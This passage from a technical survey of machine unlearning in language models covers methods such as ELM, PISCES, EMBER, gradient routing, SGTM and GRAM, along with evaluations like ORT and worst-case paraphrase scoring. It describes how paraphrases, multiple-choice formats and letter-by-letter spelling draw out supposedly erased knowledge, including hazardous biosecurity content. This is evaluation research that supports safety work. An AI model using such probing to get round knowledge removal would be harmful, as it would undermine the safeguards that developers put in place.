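ROCR and GU locate a concept by its name. Questions about a broad subject such as biological weapons don't all contain the same name, so a developer needs another way to identify the subject.

In 2024, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) used the model's own sense of what an expert would write. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, put a short prefix before each text on the subject, stating that the writer was either an expert or a novice. The model predicts different words in the two cases. ELM then trains the model, with no prefix, towards a new probability for each next token $x$:

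$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

$P$ is the original model's probability given the preceding text, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original model gives a gene's name a probability of 0.2, which becomes 0.3 after the expert prefix and 0.1 after the novice one. With $\eta = 1$, the name's new weight is $0.2 \times 0.1/0.3$, or about 0.07, before rescaling. Probability increases for words that a novice would be more likely to use.

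The prefixes define the subject in a few words, but ELM also needs a lot of training text. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages for biosecurity and 1,000 for cybersecurity. They trained small additional matrices in the early layers, with a retain loss. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU lowered it to 46.2%. With ELM, accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 63.7% to 61.6%.

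Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's hidden states. On Zephyr-7B, they did little better than chance at any layer after ELM. This supports the idea that ELM changes more than the final wording, but a simple probe can miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) looks for the concept in the model's weights. Its method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal space, and some correspond to recognisable subjects. To interpret a feature, PISCES calculates which words it makes more or less likely. A feature that promotes "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" probably concerns Harry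 Potter. The developer checks the candidate features by hand and doesn't need a forget set.

PISCES then edits the columns of the MLP matrices $W$, the vectors that a layer adds to the hidden state when it detects particular patterns. It rewrites each vector as a combination of features and selects the vectors in which a Harry Potter feature is strong. It sets that feature to a negative value in the selected vectors and converts them back. It leaves the other vectors unchanged because every conversion introduces a small error.

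Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts separately from two models. On open questions about the erased concept, accuracy fell to 14.3% of its original level in Gemma-2-2B and to 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. On similar subjects, Gemma kept 84.1% of its accuracy and Llama kept 87.6%.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the models on texts about the concept, excluding any that contained answers to the test questions. Any improvement suggests that the model still held those answers. In Llama, accuracy returned to 65.4% of its original level after PISCES, 93.2% after RMU and 103.1% after ELM, so ELM's low scores were easy to reverse, at least in this model.

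PISCES depends on the features that the autoencoder contains. It worked best on subjects such as golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well on uranium, which did not. Using a larger set of features also tended to damage general knowledge more. An autoencoder is unlikely to have a separate feature for an obscure novelist, so the method may have nothing precise to edit.

### Editing the token embeddings

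Before the first layer, a model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Most unlearning methods change the MLPs and leave the embeddings unchanged. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that the unchanged embeddings make relearning easier. The embeddings of "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" may all contain some information about Harry Potter, from which further training could restore the rest.

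Their method, EMBER, is an addition to other unlearning methods. It takes 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and approximates the embedding $e_t$ of each token in them as a sum of shared features $z_i$ with coefficients $Y_{i,t}$. For each feature, it keeps only the largest 1% of the coefficients, so that the feature belongs to a small group of tokens. It then selects the features that occur mainly in tokens from the concept's sentences, has a language model check them, and subtracts this set $F$ from the embeddings:

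$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ removes exactly the part the features account for, but larger values often worked better. EMBER edits only tokens that appear in the concept's sentences but not in the neutral ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was at most 174 tokens per concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts with four-choice questions. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens.

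They then combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP (which fine-tunes a model to suppress autoencoder features) and with their own method of editing MLP features. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 25%:

| Method | Llama, unlearned | Llama, relearned | Gemma, unlearned | Gemma, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
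| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| MLP feature edits with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

Llama scored almost the same after RMU with and without EMBER, but during relearning it regained 47 percentage points without EMBER and 25 with it. This supports the suspicion that unedited embeddings help the model recover the concept. Combining EMBER with direct edits to the MLP features limited the recovery to about 6 points on both models.

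The gains did not carry over fully to open questions. Suslik and colleagues chose their settings with multiple-choice questions, and adding EMBER to CRISP then raised Gemma's accuracy on open questions about the target concept from 2.1% to 10.1%. Accuracy on open questions about similar subjects also rose, from 41.9% to 69.1%, so part of CRISP's lower score on the target concept may have come from broader damage. PISCES did well on open questions, but Suslik and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it performed poorly on multiple choice.

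EMBER can spare other meanings of an edited token. After EMBER helped erase Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still answered correctly about Prince Harry, but responded to a question about the main character in *Harry Potter* with a request for context. Results were worse for tokens that belong more exclusively to a concept. After Valentine's Day was removed from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

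The edited tokens are English, so EMBER wouldn't suppress the concept in a language that uses other tokens. Suslik and colleagues also suspect that embeddings may contain too little information about rare or very narrow concepts for the method to work. "Hogwarts" is almost never used outside Harry Potter, but an obscure novelist's name may consist entirely of word-pieces that also occur in other people's names.

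## Preparing a model in training so that few labels suffice

To edit a concept out of a finished model, a developer must first find where the model represents it, and a concept such as an obscure novelist may have no clear location. A developer who controls the training can choose the location in advance. The model then learns the concept in a known direction or block of weights, and the developer removes it later by deleting that part.

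### Sparse concept anchoring

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tried this on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input to a few numbers and then rebuild it. The inputs were colours, each given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the concept to remove was red.

The network compresses each colour to four or five numbers and scales the result to length 1, which puts every colour on the surface of a sphere. If $\hat z_i$ is the position of colour $i$, training minimises the error in the rebuilt colours plus two more losses:

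$$L_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100} \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - \hat z_i \cdot v$$

The separation loss sums over all pairs in a batch of $B$ colours and spreads the colours over the sphere. Two colours with a cosine similarity of 0.99 add 0.37 to the sum, while two with a similarity of 0.9 add almost nothing, so the loss pushes apart only colours that nearly coincide. The anchor loss applies only to colours labelled "red", the anchor examples, and pulls them towards a fixed direction $v$, which Fraser and Wielopolski call the anchor. Because similar colours tend to get similar positions, unlabelled reds also end up near $v$.

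About 83 of the 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%, had the label. The labels were deliberately unreliable, so the same colour could be labelled "red" in one batch and unlabelled in another.

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of a colour's position that points towards red whenever the network runs. Weight ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write to the red axis and read from it. They also trained an "isolated" version of the network, with extra losses that push all colours off the red axis early in training, before the labelled reds move in. The table shows how much the mean squared error rose from a starting value of about zero:

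| Colour | Suppression | Weight ablation | Suppression, isolated | Weight ablation, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The error for red would be 0.25 if the network always answered with a middle grey, and 0.33 on average if it answered with a random colour, so the network retained little of red after ablation. But ablation without isolation also destroyed cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and nothing had stopped the network from storing it at the other end of the same axis.

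Colours close to red also lost accuracy, so the forgetting reached unlabelled examples. The error grew roughly with the square of a colour's similarity to red under suppression, and with the cube under ablation in the isolated network. The table shows the most selective network of each type from 60 training runs. Suppression was about equally selective in every run, but ablation in the isolated networks varied a good deal, which would be a problem for large language models because developers can't train one 60 times and keep the best.

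The colour networks had one or two hidden layers of at most 16 units, and Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tested the method on language. They expect that more complicated concepts may need a larger share of labels. They also point out that a language model's residual connections, which pass information from layer to layer unchanged, might let the concept bypass the chosen direction.

### Gradient routing

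Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, had already used a different method to localise concepts in language models. The method leaves the loss as it is and controls which weights each piece of training data can update. It multiplies the gradients at chosen points in the network by a mask that depends on the example. If the mask is zero everywhere except in a reserved block, the example updates only that block, which the developer deletes after training.

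A developer who could label all the relevant data could leave it out of training. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing also works when the labels are incomplete, through an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples builds useful features in the reserved block. These features then help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error to correct and so little training signal to build the same features elsewhere.

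In one test, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal state of a 303-million-parameter model. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

In a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word-pieces, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first caused general damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology papers to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss on other biology papers was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. The increase on biology papers was 0.171 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the effect went beyond those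 words. It was modest, however, and a higher loss doesn't show which facts the model had lost.

Gradient routing can also isolate behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost, but labelled which of the two it had reached in only some episodes. They routed the labelled episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, and used only the diamond module afterwards. With 5% of the squares labelled, this worked about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adapts the idea to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The method adds two small sets of weights to the model, called "retain" and "forget". When a detector flags an unwanted behaviour, training updates only the forget weights, at double strength to make up for the missing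 update to the retain weights.

### Missing and wrong labels

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption directly by withholding labels. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and targeted the 20% that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. When some of these stories had no label, routing produced more forgetting than retraining on filtered data, even after further training on 64 of the target stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most robust method, and routing did no better than RMU after a correction for general damage. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this damage grew as more data was routed.

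Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage with a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which treats text in one of three ways:

- Text that clearly belongs to the target runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that clearly doesn't belong runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
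- Uncertain text trains the whole model as usual.

Researchers used SGTM to train a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, and later removed Spanish. To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights, they compared the result with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. But SGTM harmed the model's English more than filtering did.

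Shilov and colleagues also tested labels that were wrong in realistic ways. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, using a classifier that assigned each article to a single topic. An article on a disease might count as medicine, though much of it is biology. SGTM removed more biology than a filter that dropped only the biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also kept more knowledge of those three subjects than the stricter filter did. Fine-tuning on biology undid the effect of RMU within 50 steps, but took 350 steps to undo the effect of SGTM or the stricter filter. However, SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

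Larger models give similar results. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive subject, a design called GRAM. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then measured the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the model being tested. With half of the labels missing, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

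A ratio of 0.60 is far above zero, but even perfect filtering wouldn't bring it to zero, because general text teaches much of what a model needs to predict any text. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, a model trained without one of the topics still scored 0.65 on it. With complete labels, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

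These experiments show that the methods tolerate incomplete labels, but not that a few labels suffice. The four subjects in the GRAM experiment came to about 160 million tokens, so half the labels still covered tens of millions. The list of 20 virology words is closer to what a developer could write by hand, although those words occur many times in the training data. Most of the tests removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, which may share fewer features with the labelled ones and so be harder to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

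### Several wordings for each fact

The wording of the training texts also affects how selectively a model can forget, even without reserved weights. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on a single description of every fact and the other on three paraphrases of it. They tested three models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and one of those models on the TOFU dataset as well, giving four pairs of dataset and model.

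Wu and colleagues then unlearned some of the facts with two methods, GA and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. The researchers applied each method to three kinds of forget set: the original training texts, one new wording of each fact, and several new wordings of each fact. They tested the models on wordings that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning.

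Like Patil and colleagues in their pruning experiments, Wu and colleagues scored a curve instead of one stopping point. They ran each method at several strengths, plotted the knowledge the model should keep against the target knowledge it should lose, each as a fraction of its starting value, and measured the area under the curve (Norm-AUC). If both decline at the same rate, the curve is a diagonal and the area is 0.5. If the model loses all the target knowledge before any other knowledge, the area is 1. A model that keeps 80% of its other knowledge when half of the target knowledge is gone, and then loses the rest of both at a steady rate, scores 0.65.

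Wu and colleagues also computed the area without dividing by the starting values, which brought the total to 48 comparisons. They report that the models trained on paraphrases did at least as well in 44 of them (the rounded scores in their table give 43). That count overstates the advantage, because the models trained on paraphrases had learned more to begin with. Llama-2-7B gave the right answer in an unseen wording a probability of 0.68 after training on three descriptions and 0.47 after training on one. A higher starting point enlarges the undivided area even when the forgetting is no more selective, and the paraphrase-trained models scored higher in all 24 comparisons of that area. On Norm-AUC, they scored higher in 18 comparisons, the same in one and lower in five, and the average rose only from about 0.61 to 0.63.

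In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing only the facts the model would later have to forget made them harder to remove, while paraphrasing only the other facts made unlearning more selective. When they paraphrased everything, the benefit outweighed the harm. A novelist would therefore be hard to unlearn if many sources in the training data retold the novelist's life in different words, while most other facts appeared only once.

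The way the texts grouped facts made a clearer difference. Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that each covered everything about one invented person, such as his birth year, job as an airline pilot and four children. When they tried to remove one or a few facts from such a paragraph and keep the rest, most scores were close to 0.5, meaning the models lost both at about the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. Keeping the paragraphs but removing everything about a person raised them by 0.02 to 0.13. The novelist wants the model to forget him entirely, so this is good news for him, except where he shares a paragraph with other people.

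### Requests that nobody foresaw

The main objection to preparing a model is that the developer has to know before training which concept the model will need to forget. A developer who knew that the novelist would object could have left out his texts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this paradox and reply that such requests are hard to predict. For example, one celebrity may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia page, while another is happy for them to stay. Paraphrasing the whole training set avoids the problem because it doesn't single anyone out, but its benefit was small, and it is untested on the general training that comes before fine-tuning.

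The objection is weaker for dangerous subjects, because developers already know that they may want to remove knowledge of virology or cyberattacks. They could use filtering instead, but Anthropic, whose researchers worked on both SGTM and GRAM, calls it a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. With GRAM, a developer could leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. A single training run with four modules gives 16 combinations. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

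For private individuals, a developer could make every source removable rather than guess which ones people will ask about. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, did this for about six million Wikipedia articles in a one-billion-parameter model. Each layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are active when the model trains on it. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average, so the sinks receive few conflicting updates and learn an article's particular facts before the shared neurons do. The shared neurons mainly store what many articles repeat. The design builds on the same researchers' *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which isolated memorised text but couldn't trace it to a source.

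To make the model forget an article, the developer stops using that article's sinks. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by activating the sinks of the most similar article instead. The model lost most of the facts that only the target article contained and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. GA and NPO damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In a separate model, the researchers treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never been trained on them, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

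But this is untraining, and the shared neurons may still store any fact about the novelist that other sources repeat. The developer could switch off those sources too, but would first have to find them, and switching them off would also remove whatever else only they contained. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match a source defined before training.

A developer might also move a concept after ordinary training has finished. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. The method freezes the parts that all tokens share. It then trains designated experts on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on general text with the designated ones switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. The developer doesn't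 have to choose the subject before the first training run, but still needs a labelled collection of text on it, and the novelist has supplied only three questions.

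## Reworded questions and other question formats

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget the answer to "What does Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father do for a living?" A user can ask for the same fact in other ways:

- **New wording.** "How does the father of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti earn his money?" The answer is still "florist".
- **New format.** "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father works as a ___." The answer is the same word, but the prompt is no longer a question.
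- **New answer tokens.** The user offers four occupations labelled A to D, or asks the model to spell the answer one letter at a time. The model can now reveal the fact by writing "C", or "f", "l", "o" and so on, and the unlearning never made those tokens less likely.

Multiple choice changes the format and the answer tokens together, so a failure there can have either cause.

### The ORT benchmark

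Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to compare question formats on 200 famous people. Plain questions ask for a fact directly, and letter-by-letter questions ask for the same facts one character at a time. Fill-in-the-blank sentences and four-option multiple-choice questions both cover a second set of facts. The fairest comparisons are therefore between plain and letter-by-letter questions, and between fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

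Each method that requires training used its usual kind of text. GA and NPO used ordinary prose about the person. Refusal tuning used questions paired with replies such as "I don't have that information." Direct preference optimization (DPO), from which NPO was derived, used a refusal as the preferred answer and the model's own biography of the person as the rejected one. Concept redirection (ROCR) involves no training and makes the model treat the person as someone else.

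The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell on Llama-3-8B, as a percentage of its original value. The first number in each cell is for the person to forget, and the second is for knowledge that the model should keep:

| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.47 / 8.43 | 48.95 / 20.98 | 20.03 / 8.35 | 14.62 / 4.22 |
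| NPO | 46.81 / 6.35 | 53.37 / 21.27 | 19.63 / 6.92 | 17.33 / 5.32 |
| Refusal tuning | 58.12 / 48.11 | 34.03 / 29.11 | 5.67 / 5.29 | 19.23 / 13.91 |
| DPO | 48.89 / 33.03 | 27.32 / 20.42 | 4.45 / 1.20 | 11.63 / 6.07 |
| Redirection | 71.47 / 3.47 | 59.62 / 7.82 | 24.50 / 3.13 | 28.72 / 1.83 |

Of the four trained methods, refusal tuning had the largest effect on plain questions (58.12%) and almost none on multiple choice. But it also lowered the probability of correct answers that the model should have kept by 48.11%, because the model had mostly learned to decline questions regardless of whom they were about.

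The multiple-choice column makes every method look somewhat worse than it is, because a model with no information about the person would still give the correct option a probability of about 25%. The original model gave it 71.48%. GA lowered this to 57.16%, which is 31% of the way to chance. Redirection got 38% of the way and refusal tuning 9%. Even on this scale, all three methods did much worse than on the fill-in-the-blank questions, which test the same facts.

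Redirection did best in every column and did the least damage to other knowledge, but the model still gave the correct option a probability of 54%. The options may help the model answer. One question gives King's full name and date of birth and lists author, actor, musician and painter as the options.

A large fall in probability doesn't always change what the model writes. When Ye and colleagues asked what pseudonym Stephen King has published under, the models unlearned with GA, NPO and refusal tuning all still answered "Richard Bachman".

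Results on Mistral-7B show why the second number in each cell matters. A plus sign marks a rise:

| Method | Plain question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 42.50 / 16.12 | 41.21 / 15.99 | 3.04 / 1.20 | 54.78 / 41.51 |
| NPO | 53.13 / 27.39 | 55.17 / 31.61 | 3.50 / 0.76 | 79.51 / 71.56 |
| Refusal tuning | 33.13 / 13.49 | 24.48 / 35.37 | 11.41 / 12.19 | +3.21 / +7.43 |
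| DPO | 36.23 / 15.76 | 38.07 / 29.06 | 10.84 / 11.04 | 51.42 / 45.35 |
| Redirection | 58.99 / 7.24 | 44.89 / 6.43 | 18.67 / 1.94 | 22.21 / +3.25 |

NPO mainly removed the model's ability to spell out answers. On letter-by-letter questions, the model lost 79.51% on the target knowledge, the highest transfer figure in either table, but it also lost 71.56% on the knowledge it should have kept. Refusal tuning and DPO seem to transfer better to multiple choice on Mistral than on Llama, but on Mistral the other knowledge fell by as much or slightly more. Only redirection lowered multiple-choice scores substantially for the target and little for the rest.

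Multiple choice is not always the hardest question format for unlearning to affect. RMU brought accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions close to chance after training only on papers and documents. Ye and colleagues didn't include RMU in ORT, so it is unclear whether RMU could also bring accuracy on multiple-choice questions about one person close to chance without disabling related knowledge.

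### Why the form of the question matters

In refusal tuning, every training example is a short question followed by a refusal, so the model can lower its loss by declining short questions in general. None of the examples show it refusing a multiple-choice prompt, where the expected answer is a letter.

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in tests of general ability. Refusal tuning and DPO hardly changed Llama's scores on two multiple-choice tests, but clearly lowered its score on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. A developer who checks for damage only with multiple-choice tests would miss the drop.

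GA and NPO train on prose, so they don't depend on a question format. They lower the probability of particular tokens in particular contexts, such as "1947" in a text about Stephen King. To answer a multiple-choice question about his year of birth, the model has to recall the year, find it among the options and write the letter beside it. If the model can still recall the year, lowering the probability of writing "1947" does little to stop it from writing "A". Spelling avoids the suppression in a similar way, since a model represents "Bachman" and the separate letters B, a, c, h, m, a, n as different tokens. On Llama, GA lowered the probability of the correct answer by 42.47% on plain questions but by only 14.62% when the model had to spell the same answers.

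New wording can expose a further problem, because the probability that GA takes from one answer has to go to others. A model gives each possible next token a score $u$ and converts the scores to probabilities $p$. If GA could adjust the scores directly, a step of size $\eta$ against the forbidden token $y$ would change them by

$$\Delta u_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta u_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

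The alternatives that were already likely gain the most. Suppose that the single-token answers "florist", "flower-seller" and "doctor" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After one large step with $\eta = 5$, "florist" falls to 0.05 and "flower-seller" rises to 0.85, while "doctor" stays at 0.10. The model has mostly stopped answering "florist", but it still reveals the fact by answering "flower-seller".

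NPO follows the same gradient with a smaller weight, so it moves probability in the same direction. In a real model, the two answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one may also lower the other's. But the problem does occur in practice. As evidence, Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments that Li and others published in 2025.

ORT measures only the probability of the original answer, so it would count the move from "florist" to "flower-seller" as successful forgetting.

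### Average and worst-case scores

A test that accepts any correct answer has to grade meaning, and word overlap can be a poor measure of it. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Unlearning That Lasts*. When the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the word-overlap score ROUGE is 0.5 for "Paris is the capital of France" but 0.83 for "The capital of France is Marseille". They therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether each answer was correct. Six human evaluators checked 360 of its decisions and largely agreed with them.

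They also changed how the scores are combined. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording $j$ of fact $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, with $N$ facts and $K$ wordings of each. The average and worst-case scores are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}$$

In the worst-case score, a fact counts as known if any wording draws it out. For example, a developer might test four facts about Al-Kuwaiti in five wordings each and get these results:

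| Fact | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Known in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's job | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Mother's job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First prize | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A test that used only the first wording would report 0%. The average is 3 out of 20, or 15%, and the worst case is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If all three correct answers had been about his father's job, the average would still be 15%, but the worst case would be only 25%. The worst case is a suitable measure for a novelist who wants nobody to be able to get these facts from the model.

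The worst-case score also rises with the number of wordings. If a model answers each wording correctly 5% of the time, independently of the others, then at least one of 15 wordings will reveal the fact with probability $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%. Scores from tests with different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable. Lucky guesses also raise the score. Many TOFU questions are yes-or-no questions, and a model that guesses on 15 wordings of one is almost certain to be right at least once.

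Singh and colleagues wrote a new dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), whose answers are mostly specific dates, names and places, which makes them difficult to guess. It has 100 questions whose answers the model should forget, covering five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. Three small language models wrote 15 paraphrases of each question. The researchers also asked every paraphrase a second time after three unrelated questions with their answers, which encourages the model being tested to keep answering.

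They applied the same evaluation, with nine paraphrases per question, to models that had unlearned ten people from RWKU. The table shows the percentage of facts that Phi-3-Mini still gave:

| Method | Plain, one wording | Plain, worst case | Blank, one wording | Blank, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | 78.6 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
| GA (low learning rate) | 40.5 | 68.7 | 44.0 | 73.3 |
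| DPO | 28.2 | 42.0 | 31.9 | 48.2 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 50.4 | 33.7 | 55.4 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 22.1 | 4.8 | 22.3 |

GradDiff appeared to have removed every fact that the plain questions tested, but more than a fifth of those facts came back under other wordings. The ranking of methods also changed, with NPO beating DPO on plain questions in one wording but losing to it in the worst case. RWKU's adversarial questions, which include rephrased and translated ones, recovered only 12.7% after GradDiff.

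GradDiff's leaks look rather haphazard. Paraphrases alone revealed 11.5% of the facts behind the plain questions, and paraphrases asked after unrelated questions revealed 12.4%. Together they revealed 22.1%, so the two groups of facts barely overlapped. The model seems to have kept weak traces of many facts, and different prompts reveal different ones, so a developer couldn't find them all with a few extra questions.

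Adding question formats didn't always reveal more remaining knowledge. On LPF, Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank questions and questions that gave the first few letters of the answer. Across six unlearning methods, these formats uncovered one more fact that could still be recovered, after unlearning with NPO. They didn't add multiple-choice questions, the format where ORT found the largest gaps.

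*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) also describes stress-test sets that reveal knowledge a model has retained after seeming to forget it.

### A bounded loss with a refusal as its target

Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the target. This resembles refusal tuning, but the loss is different. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

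$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure that can grow without limit, whereas the JSD never exceeds $\log 2$. On the forget set, JensUn minimises the JSD between the model's predictions and the words "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. On the retain set, it minimises the JSD between the model's predictions and those of the original model.

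The two divergences differ most at the start of training. If the model gives the next refusal token a probability $q$, the sizes of the gradients on its scores are

$$\lVert \nabla D_{\text{KL}} \rVert_1 = 2(1 - q) \qquad\qquad \lVert \nabla\, \text{JSD} \rVert_1 = q(1 - q)\log\frac{1 + q}{q}$$

| Probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
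| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Before unlearning, the model almost never answers "No idea", so the KL gradient is largest in the first steps. The retain loss can't counteract it yet, because its gradient is zero while the model is still identical to the original. With the JSD, both gradients start near zero and grow together.

For each LPF question, one model wrote five paraphrases for training and three other models wrote the test paraphrases, so the test wordings differed from the training wordings. The worst-case score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 76% to 0% with JensUn, 1% with KL, 2% with GradDiff, 6% with NPO and 12% with RMU. JensUn's clearest advantage was in the quality of the model's other answers. In comparisons with the original model, where 0.5 means equally good, JensUn scored 0.48, KL 0.36 and GradDiff 0.22. The choice of divergence therefore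 hardly affected transfer to new wordings, but it did reduce the loss of quality in other answers.

The training paraphrases weren't essential either. When Singh and colleagues trained on only the original wording for 60 epochs instead of ten, the worst-case scores were 0% for JensUn and GradDiff, 3% for NPO and 19% for RMU. After only five epochs of the same training, RMU's worst-case score was 43 points above its single-wording score. Some dependence on wording may therefore come from stopping too early, when the model only narrowly fails the trained question and a slight rephrasing is enough to restore the answer.

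JensUn's refusals spread less than those in ORT. Singh and colleagues asked 400 questions about related events, each in ten wordings, and 4.2% of the answers were refusals or fragments of refusals. The rate was higher for subjects close to some targets, reaching 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars.

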